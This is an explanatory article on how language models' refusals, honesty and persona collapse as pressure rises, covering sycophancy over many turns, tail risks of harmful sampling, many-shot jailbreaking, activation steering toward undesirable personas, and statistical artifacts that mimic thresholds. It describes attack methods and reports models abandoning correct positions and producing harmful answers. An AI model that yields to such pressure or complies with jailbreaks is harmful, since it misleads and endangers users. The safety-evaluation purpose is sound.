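# Threshold collapses in the safe behavior of language models under rising pressure

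## What does it mean for safe behavior to collapse at a threshold?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to refuse dangerous requests, to stay honest and to keep a steady, helpful character. These behaviors usually hold in short tests. They can fail when pressure on the model grows: when Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a simulated user keep disputing a correct position, for example, the share of conversations in which a chat model failed to hold it rose from 0–57% within 5 turns to 20–97% within 25, depending on the model and the subject. (A turn is one user message and one reply.)

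A collapse is a change from mostly safe to mostly unsafe behavior. Developers would like to know how close a model is to collapse before they release it. This is much easier to tell if the change is gradual than if it is sudden, because a gradual change produces some failures even in mild tests.

### Where refusals, honesty and persona come from

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum discussions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that to predict this text well, the model must simulate the people and characters in it, which the paper calls personas. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and inaccurate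 or harmful ones less likely. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification of good conduct.

Marks and colleagues think post-training selects and refines one persona among the many that pre-training produced, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Neither stage installs a rule that the program then executes. In three open models, Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that tracks how close a model is to its default Assistant character. They concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to that character. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that even the people shaping the Assistant "don't fully know" who it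 is.

The companies' written rules are targets for training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer cultivated judgment to strict rules, apart from a few hard constraints, and warn that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document's ideals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measure how well models comply with OpenAI's spec on 596 short prompts. Even in these simple everyday scenarios, with no pressure on the models, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise in real use.

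### A refusal has a probability

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore refuse a request one time and comply with the same request another time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors the most likely options.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same decision (refuse, partly comply or comply). Decisions varied most where it is unclear what counts as harmful, above all in requests for copyrighted text.

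A model that answers a request safely 20 times may still answer it harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful queries. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Angell and colleagues point out that a one-in-a-million chance of harm, over a million queries a day, yields one harmful output a day on average.

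Repetition of this kind is different from pressure, which changes the probability of a harmful answer on each attempt. Asking the same question k times, each time afresh, leaves that probability the same and only makes it more likely that at least one answer will be harmful.

### Pressure variables

A pressure variable is a quantity that a tester raises step by step. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) raised two in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The first was the number N of in-context examples, which are sample exchanges placed in the prompt. They used up to 128, each answering a question in the manner of an undesirable persona. The second was the strength m of activation steering. They took the model's average activations on one set of prompts, subtracted the average on a contrasting set, and added the difference, multiplied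 by m, to the activations while the model ran. Anyone can supply examples, but steering requires access to the model's internals.

In conversations, the variable is often the number of rounds of argument, counted by the turn t. In groups, it can be the number of dissenting peers (other participants, human or artificial, who back a wrong answer). Conversation length alone is a looser measure, because a model can drift without anyone arguing with it and can also talk for a long time without drifting. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks kept their models in the default persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own workings pulled them away from it. The variable can also be how demanding a task is. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) varies how much an agent (a model that acts in an environment over many steps) has to keep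 track of, and how strongly the parts depend on one another. It measures success at the task, so its results are about capability and apply to safety only by analogy.

These quantities have no common unit, so nobody can say how many rounds of argument equal a given steering strength. A model that withstands a lot of one kind of pressure may give way quickly under another.

### Response curves and log-odds

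A response curve plots the probability of unsafe behavior against a pressure variable. Its threshold is the pressure at which that probability reaches a stated level, 50% unless otherwise noted. For many purposes a 50% chance of unsafe behavior is far too high, so the 1% point, the pressure at which the probability reaches 1%, also matters.

Many response curves are S-shaped, or sigmoid. They are flat near zero, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%. The shape is easier to understand in log-odds. If p is the probability of unsafe behavior, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)) converts log-odds back to probability. It turns a straight line in log-odds into a standard sigmoid.

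| Log-odds | Odds, unsafe to safe | Probability of unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.25% |
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

Each row adds 2 to the log-odds. The first step raises the probability by about 1.5 percentage points, which a tester running fifty trials would probably miss. The third raises it by 38 points because it falls on the steep part of the curve, not because anything special happens inside the model at that step.

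Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Within a moderate range of m, steering shifted the log-odds of the unwanted answer roughly linearly, while the probability stayed low at first and then climbed fast. They therefore warn that behavior "might suddenly and dramatically change" once context or steering passes some threshold, where "suddenly" describes the change in probability.

### Three meanings of "abrupt"

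Ecologists have studied the same ambiguity for decades, since a lake can turn from clear to murky in more than one way. *Alternative stable ecological states observed after a biological invasion*, a study of dung beetles and climate, describes three responses to a changing driver: a linear shift, a threshold response without hysteresis, and a threshold response with it. Hysteresis means that behavior depends on past as well as present pressure, so a system that collapses at one level of pressure does not recover at that same level when the pressure falls. For language models, it helps to divide the abrupt cases slightly differently.

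The mildest case is a steep but continuous curve, like the sigmoid above. The model then fails rarely, but not never, well below the threshold, and testers can find these failures by running more trials at each pressure and testing more pressures between the lowest and the highest. If the log-odds of failure are linear in pressure, a tester can also measure the slope at low pressure and extrapolate to higher pressures.

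Testers get no such help from a true jump, where the probability stays at its floor up to some pressure and is high at the next. This could happen in a chat service that drops the oldest messages once a conversation passes a fixed length. If the safety instructions were in the first message, they would disappear at a specific turn. A tester who stopped before that turn would see no sign of the problem, however many trials they ran, and could find it only by testing past that turn.

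Jumps are hard to establish, though. Examples and turns come in whole numbers, and testers try only some of them, so a steep slope between two tested values looks exactly like a jump. Despite its title, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* describes what it locates only as an "operational finite-grid boundary". *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives a formula for a tipping point, demonstrates it in the small model GPT-2, and checks it on six models in all. A formula that correctly predicts where behavior tips is useful, but it does not by itself show whether behavior jumps there or just changes steeply.

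In the remaining case, the system has two stable states, and over some range of pressure it can be in either, depending on its history. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that restoring a lake or reef that has tipped usually requires reducing the pressure on it to well below the level at which the trouble began. Something similar is plausible in a conversation, because the model reads its own earlier replies, and one concession may make another more likely. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests for this and reports that a wrong answer can still influence the model after an ordinary instruction to start over, so easing the pressure may not undo the failure. Testers therefore need to lower the pressure as well as raise it. They also need to start separate trials in fresh conversations, or the result at one pressure will depend on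 what came before.

We cannot distinguish this last case from a steep curve by watching behavior only as pressure rises. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, give five criteria for a critical transition, the ecological name for a shift between two stable states: an abrupt shift, positive feedback, a gradually changing driver, states that cluster around separate values, and hysteresis. A steep threshold-like response can meet the first four. When they examined plankton records from nine lakes, several with previously reported regime shifts, they found only four records that fitted a critical transition. This is a good reason to be cautious about using the term "tipping point" for language models based on one steep graph.

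There may also be no threshold. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) began with pilot data from multi-agent systems that suggested a sudden worsening as the proportion of a safety intervention rose. In a larger dataset covering 16 languages, a line with a bend fitted no better than a straight one. Harm grew roughly in proportion to the dose, so there was no low range in which raising the dose added no harm.

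### The safety margin

The safety margin is the distance between the pressure expected in use and the pressure at which unsafe behavior reaches a stated tolerable rate. It closely resembles what Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, following the ecologist C. S. Holling, call ecological resilience, which is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another state. Unlike ecological resilience, the safety margin depends heavily on a tolerable rate that somebody has to choose.

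Suppose the log-odds of unsafe behavior in a hypothetical model A start at −6 and rise by 0.2 with each unit of pressure. A then reaches a 50% chance of unsafe behavior at a pressure of 30. If users typically apply a pressure of 5, the margin below that threshold is 25. The margin is only 2 for someone who can tolerate at most a 1% chance, which A reaches at a pressure of 7. Someone who can tolerate only 0.1% has no margin, because A exceeds that rate even without pressure.

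Two more imaginary models, B and C, start from the same log-odds of −6 as model A. Model B's log-odds rise three times as fast as A's. Model C's stay at −6 until the pressure reaches 20, then jump to 4. With no pressure, all three fail 0.25% of the time, so no test at that level can tell them apart, however large it is. At a pressure of 5, A fails in 0.67% of trials, B in 4.7% and C still in 0.25%. A few hundred trials at this pressure would distinguish B from the others. They would hardly separate A from C, and if they did, C would look safer. At a pressure of 25, A fails 27% of the time and C 98%.

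Predicting behavior at high pressure from results at low pressure therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, and the low-pressure results may not be enough to test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem with judging models by their outputs. Whether good test behavior carries over to deployment depends on the mechanism that produced it, and two models with identical outputs may work quite differently inside.

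A single margin for a whole model is also somewhat misleading, because each question has its own response curve, called the item-level curve. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no adversarial intent, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in a small probability adds about 4.6 to the log-odds. For model A, that has the same effect as 23 units of pressure, far more than its margin of 2 at the 1% level. The requests closest to failure can be well past their tolerable rate while the average over all requests still looks safe.

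## When is an abrupt collapse only an effect of measurement?

The shape of a response curve depends on the model and on how testers score the answers, combine them and draw the graph. Four common choices can make a smooth change look like a threshold or hide a real threshold: all-or-nothing scoring, averaging over many questions, the scale of the horizontal axis, and counting every run that has failed at any point so far.

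### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long (a token is the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step) and counts as a success only if every token is right. If each token independently has a 0.90 probability of being right, the probability that the whole answer is right is 0.90^50, or about 0.5%. At 0.95 per token it is 8%, and at 0.99 it is 61%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually, from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5. Someone who ran 50 trials at 0.90 per token would see no successes about 78% of the time, and might conclude that the model could not do the task.

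In safety tests, if graders call an answer harmful only when it contains every step of a procedure, the harmful rate stays low for a long time before it climbs. If one unsafe action in a 50-action task makes the whole run unsafe, the rate of unsafe runs climbs early. When the chance of an unsafe action is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, the chance of an unsafe run is 5%, 39% or 92%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a cut-off on a graded score has a similar effect. If graders rate harm from 0 to 10 and count 7 or more as unsafe, a slow drift in typical ratings from 6 to 8 can raise the unsafe rate from near zero to near 100%.

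Researchers first debated this question about abilities rather than safety. Some abilities seemed to be missing in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones, and became known as "emergent". In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability appeared abruptly when they scored the outputs by exact match, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in small image-reconstruction networks. The networks' error fell smoothly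 with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want the exact answer, since a user who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Wei also showed that on one task, transliteration into a phonetic alphabet, even a continuous measure of error had a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found that scores on two exam benchmarks rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, both in accuracy and on two continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticized the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to scan BIG-Bench for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their cut-off, though most people would call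 that a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues said that real emergent abilities remained possible, and a survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

Wei's first point also applies to safety. If complete harmful answers go from 0.5% to 61%, that is a real increase in harm, even if the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The scoring rule only casts doubt on the inference that something inside the model changed abruptly at that point. If testers can measure a smooth underlying quantity, it can warn them before the increase.

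The 50-token calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not. Tokens in a refusal are probably very far from independent, since a reply that opens by declining usually goes on declining. Multiplying probabilities therefore probably works better for long tasks with many separate actions than for a single refusal.

### Averaging over questions

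A model might answer each of 100 questions safely every time up to some threshold pressure and unsafely every time beyond it. If the thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the average failure rate rises in a straight line, by one percentage point per unit of pressure, even though the model switches abruptly on every question. If most of the thresholds are close to 50 instead, the average follows a sigmoid, which is steeper when the thresholds are closer together.

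An average can also stay flat while the results on individual questions change a lot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent a model 100 harmful prompts at different temperature settings. The average chance that a single attempt succeeded hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts spread out considerably as the temperature rose.

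Opposite trends within a benchmark can produce an apparent threshold. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of the exam benchmark MMLU by difficulty and compared 56 models. As models grew, performance on easy questions first rose and then fell, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. (For example, small models tended to overlook the "doesn't" in a question about where heat doesn't flow.) The two trends roughly canceled, so the overall score barely changed. Once performance on the easy questions began to improve again, both groups rose together and the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the sharp rise on three datasets from the smaller models alone, which suggests that splitting the questions by difficulty can reveal a warning hidden by the average.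 But this doesn't explain away every jump, since the rise on MMLU and on arithmetic was still sharp on their continuous score.

Differences between questions can also look like a tipping point in a group. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalyzed 6,400 discussions among language-model agents, covering 40 questions. When all questions are pooled, groups ended up right more often if more of their agents started out right. This rising curve mostly reflected how hard the questions were, so the point where it crosses 50% need not be a tipping point. On an easy question, most agents start out right and the group ends up right too. Depending on the model, differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in the starting share. Within a single question, the correlation between starting share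 and outcome was only 0.04 to 0.27.

### The choice of axis

Testers often plot pressure on a logarithmic axis, where each step doubles or quadruples the pressure. Suppose the probability of unsafe behavior after N in-context examples is N/(N + 64).

| Examples, N | Probability of unsafe behavior |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 5.9% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 256 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 94% |

When the rows are equally spaced, the curve is a sigmoid that is steepest at 64 examples. On a linear axis, it is steepest at the start, where each example adds about 1.5 percentage points. By 64 examples, each one adds only 0.4 points, and later examples add even less. That graph shows no sign of a threshold, though the probability still reaches 50% at 64 examples.

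Critics raised the same objection to emergent abilities. Wei replied that one published jump, between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, remains visible on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis suits model size because developers scale models up by multiples. For pressure, the choice of axis depends on how the pressure builds up in use. A conversation grows one turn at a time, so a linear axis is usually the better default. A logarithmic axis may suit long prompts, where someone can double the number of examples at once.

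Stretching or squeezing the pressure axis changes how steep a curve looks, but it cannot create or remove a true jump. If the failure rate goes from 1% at one pressure to 90% at the next, with nothing in between, it does so on any axis. A claim that a curve is steep should therefore include units, for instance the number of additional turns over which the failure rate rises from 10% to 90%.

### Rates that can only rise

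Some tests report the share of conversations in which the model has failed at least once so far. That share never decreases, and it rises even if the model gets no weaker. With a constant 3% chance of failing on each turn, 14% of conversations will have failed by turn 5, 53% by turn 25 and 95% by turn 100. The curve passes 50% at about turn 23, although the model is no more likely to fail on that turn than on any other. The increase in *SPINE* between 5 and 25 turns of argument is cumulative in this way, so it does not by itself show that persistence wears a model down. We would need the hazard to show that, which is the chance of failing on the next turn given no failure so far.

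Repeated attempts behave in the same way. If one attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. On each item, the chance that all k attempts failed shrank exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across items usually approached 100% much more slowly, along a power law, because a few items had extremely small chances of success on each attempt.

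An average across prompts can be misleading. Suppose half the prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. After 10 attempts each, 33% of the prompts will have succeeded at least once, after 50 attempts 52%, and after 100 attempts 55%. The curve seems to level off at about half because almost all the prompts in the first group have already succeeded. This doesn't mean the model has lasting protection against the others, since each of them is as likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

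Cumulative rates are also easy to compare wrongly. A success rate over many attempts measures something different from a success rate for one attempt, so a gap between them may not show which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

### What would show a real threshold

The most useful check is to repeat each question many times at each pressure. Suppose a model is tested once on each of 100 questions at the same pressure and fails half of them. It might always fail those 50 and never the others, or it might fail every question half the time. A second round of tests separates these cases, because in the first case the model will fail the same 50 questions again. Only repeated trials can show how the failure rate on each question changes with pressure, which is needed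 to tell whether that change is abrupt.

Graded scores help with the all-or-nothing problem. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how strongly a model favored words typical of compliance over words typical of refusal at each token. They tested four models against three kinds of attack, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. Two combinations with almost the same success rate, 55.0% and 56.7%, were about one unit apart on the graded scale, where one unit is the gap between typical harmful and harmless requests in the same format. The average margin over the first five tokens ranked a successful attack above a failed one 77% of the time. Such a score might reveal that a model is moving toward failure while its yes/no results are still perfect. However, it is far from exact, the fixed word lists worked less well on one of the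 models, and testers need access to the model's token scores.

Evidence for two coexisting states has to come from the spread of results, because an average hides it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. They repeated the training hundreds of times at each network size, with different random starting values. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the network had learned the skill. Someone looking at one run per size could therefore see a sudden jump, even though the average over all runs changed much more smoothly. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

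They found the same thing in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it on a mixture with 10% exam questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak, rejected a single peak at p < 0.001, again on a continuous score. These jumps are hard to dismiss as a product of the metric, although the probability of landing in the better cluster changed gradually across sizes.

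The equivalent test for pressure would be to run one question many times at one fixed pressure and score each response on a graded scale. Two clusters of scores would not prove that the model has two stable states, because a model whose responses open at random with either refusal or compliance would also produce two clusters, with no dependence on its history. Stronger evidence would come from starting the same model in different conditions, holding the pressure constant, and checking whether it ends up behaving differently.

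Fukushima tested groups of agents, setting how many began with the right answer. A single agent's chance of siding with the right answer changed smoothly with the messages it read. But when many such agents read one another's messages, the mathematics allows the group to settle on either the right or the wrong answer, with a tipping point between them, so smooth individual responses don't rule out a threshold in the group. For one model, the predicted tipping point didn't appear, and the right answer won fewer than half the discussions no matter how many agents began with it. For a second model, predictions based on single agents matched the group outcomes in 15 of 16 conditions.

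### Comparing curves with and without a break

A statistical test can check whether the data justify a break in the curve. The usual measure is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. Lower is better. Each extra parameter adds 2, so a more complicated curve scores better only if its improved fit lowers the AIC by more than the extra parameters raise it. The result also depends on which unbroken curve is used for comparison. A smooth sigmoid is not straight, so with enough data a bent line will score better than a straight one even where there is no break. For a response curve in probabilities, a line that is straight in log-odds is a fairer comparison.

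The 16-language study mentioned earlier, Fukui's *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), is a good example of such a test. It simulated groups of ten agents living in a closed facility under coercion that grew over 15 turns. Fukui varied how many of the agents received a written instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. This number is the dose of a safety measure rather than a pressure, but the statistical question is the same.

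The idea of a threshold came from a Japanese-language pilot that tested 11 doses, from zero to ten instructed agents, with two runs at each. In a later experiment with 150 runs, scores on Fukui's index of collective pathology had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.2 among Japanese groups at the same dose. If the pilot was equally noisy, an average of two runs would typically have been off by 0.9 to 1.5. The difference between zero and ten instructed agents in the pilot was only 1.5, so chance could easily have produced a step. The 150-run experiment found no significant curvature in Japanese or English.

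Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, all with Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to 0, 3, 5, 7 or all 10 agents. Before collecting the results for the three middle doses, Fukui registered a test that required a line with a bend at 50% to beat a straight line by more than 2 AIC points. Both outcomes were indices built from keyword counts. The pathology index rises with private asides and sexual content and falls with protective speech. The dissociation index rises with private asides and protective speech and falls with sexual content, and is meant to capture agents who voice concern without acting on it.

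The model with the bend scored 1.5 points better than the model without it on the pathology index and 1.9 points worse on the dissociation index, so neither result counted as support under the registered rule. If the bend adds one parameter, it can worsen the score by at most 2 points, which happens when it doesn't improve the fit at all. The bend therefore did almost nothing for the fit on the dissociation index, but it did improve the fit on the pathology index.

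The pathology result is also harder to interpret because the index moved in opposite directions in different languages. With ten instructed agents instead of none, it was 2.49 lower in English and 1.87 higher in Dutch. Breaks in opposite directions could cancel in a pooled fit, much as the easy and hard questions did for Wu and Lo. Cancellation is less of a concern for dissociation, which rose in 15 of the 16 languages.

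Fukui concludes that "there is no safe dose," which goes further than the test allows. Fukui tested for a bend only at 50%, and no group in the 16-language experiment had one or two instructed agents, so the analysis could have missed a flat stretch at the lowest doses.

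## How does behavior change as in-context examples accumulate?

In-context examples are a convenient way to vary pressure because testers can add them one at a time and measure the exact probability that the model assigns to an undesired answer after each addition. Researchers have fitted several formulas to such measurements, and all of them describe a smooth change, even where the behavior itself seems to change suddenly.

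### A power law in the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with sample exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, then made a request that the model should refuse. The models usually still refused after a handful of examples, but harmful replies became more common as the number rose to 256.

The negative log-likelihood of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. For the undesired answer, the measured value fell roughly along a power law as the number of examples grew, meaning that each doubling of the examples reduced it by about the same proportion.

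Suppose the negative log-likelihood of the undesired answer is 4 after one example and halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. The probability of that answer is then 1.8% after one example, 14% after 4, 37% after 16, 61% after 64 and 78% after 256. The answer goes from unlikely to likely without a sudden jump at any particular number of examples.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports a similar power law for harmless tasks. The vulnerability therefore seems to come from in-context learning, the general ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Developers can't simply remove that ability, because users rely on it. It often took fewer examples to jailbreak larger models, and Anthropic suggests this is because they learn better from context.

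### Delaying the change or flattening it

A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Safety training can raise the line, which makes the undesired answer less likely at every number of examples, or it can make the line less steep. In the illustration above, 16 examples bring the negative log-likelihood down to 1. If training doubles the negative log-likelihood everywhere, reaching 1 takes 64 examples. If training makes the line half as steep, it takes 256, and if the line becomes flat, no number of examples is enough.

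In the 2024 experiments, training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples needed before it gave harmful replies. Anthropic had better results from screening and altering prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, but got a different result from training. They trained the model on about 4,000 dialogues. Some had a long run of bad replies followed by a proper final answer, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Training made the line less steep on all four of their test sets, and on some it no longer sloped toward the undesired answer. The table gives the share of inappropriate replies on two of the sets, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

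| Test set and model | No examples | 4 examples | 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, original model | 2% | 42% | 96% |
| Insults, after training | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, original model | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, after training | 2% | 2% | 2% |

On the harmful requests, the original model did no worse with four examples than with none, so a tester who stopped at four would have had no reason to worry. When the examples showed insults instead, four were nearly enough for the same model to reach the 50% threshold.

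The trained model still learned a new task from examples as well as before, so the training had not worked by disabling in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the 2024 work failed because they varied the speaker labels in the sample dialogues. Without that variety, the resistance did not carry over to dialogues unlike the training data.

They tested only up to 48 examples because the model can read only 8,192 tokens. They extended the fitted line to estimate that the trained model would start to fail on one set of harmful requests at about 256 examples, roughly four times as much text as it can read. If that is right, the model can't in practice read enough examples to fail this way. But 256 is more than five times the largest number of examples they tested, so the estimate relies on the trend continuing well beyond the data, and a version of the model with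 a longer context window would need new tests.

### Two competing concepts

The power law describes how the probability changes, but not why. Bigelow and colleagues raised both the number of examples and the strength of steering, and they propose an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

They start with two competing concepts. One is a persona, such as a narcissist, and the other is everything that is not that persona, including the default Assistant. The probability that the model answers in line with the persona is what Bigelow and colleagues call its "belief" in the persona. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two concepts after some examples:

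odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under the persona ÷ their probability under the alternative)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after the examples equal the log-odds before them, b, plus a term for the evidence in the examples. If post-training has made a persona unlikely, b is well below zero.

In these experiments, every example fits the persona and contradicts the alternative. If each one counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. The power law implies that later examples count for less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the n-th example contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant and α, the discount exponent, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 there is no discount, and later examples lose weight faster as α approaches 1. The contributions of N examples add up to approximately A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α), or γN^(1−α)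 for short. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match what earlier researchers had measured; it does not follow from Bayes' theorem.

Steering comes in as a change to the starting odds. A common hypothesis about neural networks is that they represent concepts as directions in their activations. If so, adding a persona's direction with strength m should change the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The constant a measures how strongly the model responds to that direction. The complete formula is then:

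log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona overtakes its alternative where the log-odds cross zero. Solving for N gives the threshold, which Bigelow and colleagues write as N*:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is above zero, no such crossing exists, because the model already favors the persona with no examples in context.

### A worked example

Let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are then −6 + √N. The last two columns of the table add steering with a·m = 2.

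| Examples, N | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.75% |

The threshold is 36 examples without steering and 16 with it. Without steering, the probability passes 1% at about 2 examples and reaches 10% at about 14 and 90% at about 67.

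The log-odds of failure rise smoothly as examples accumulate, and each example adds less than the one before. The first adds 1, while the 36th adds only 0.08. Someone who tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples would see failure rates of about 4%, 12%, 42% and 88%, and might well report a sudden collapse somewhere after 16. The failure rate climbs quickly there because the log-odds are moving through the steep part of the sigmoid.

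The formula also shows why safety training might only delay a failure. Training that lowered b from −6 to −8 would move the threshold from 36 to 64 examples, and lowering it to −12 would move it to 144. However low b is, N^(1−α) keeps growing and eventually offsets it. To do more than delay the failure, training would have to reduce γ, the weight of the examples, or increase the discount. Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter lines look like this kind of change, but the match is approximate because they measured the likelihood of whole replies rather than the odds between two answers.

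### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, yes or no. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

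They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each combination of 25 values of N, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths within a moderate range, they averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona.

To check the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over the five personas, was r = 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the thresholds N*, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations were similar for the other two models, except for Qwen's thresholds (0.91). The formula also worked for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B (r = 0.98), which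 took on the personas after only a few examples, and for a task in which the examples swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" (r = 0.96).

These figures are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they don't show that testers can forecast a collapse from short prompts. The predictions interpolated between steering strengths, and the data used to fit the formula always included prompts with up to 128 examples, so no test predicted results for long prompts from short ones alone. A correlation across all probabilities also depends mostly on predicting the large swing from near 0% to near 100%. Predicting a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate was 2% would lower the correlation by almost nothing, although the error would matter a great deal to a developer.

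Averaging also limits the evidence for smoothness. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than the raw data. Each average covers many different questions, so the curves for individual questions could be steeper. The evidence for smoothness is therefore better for the persona as a whole than for any one question.

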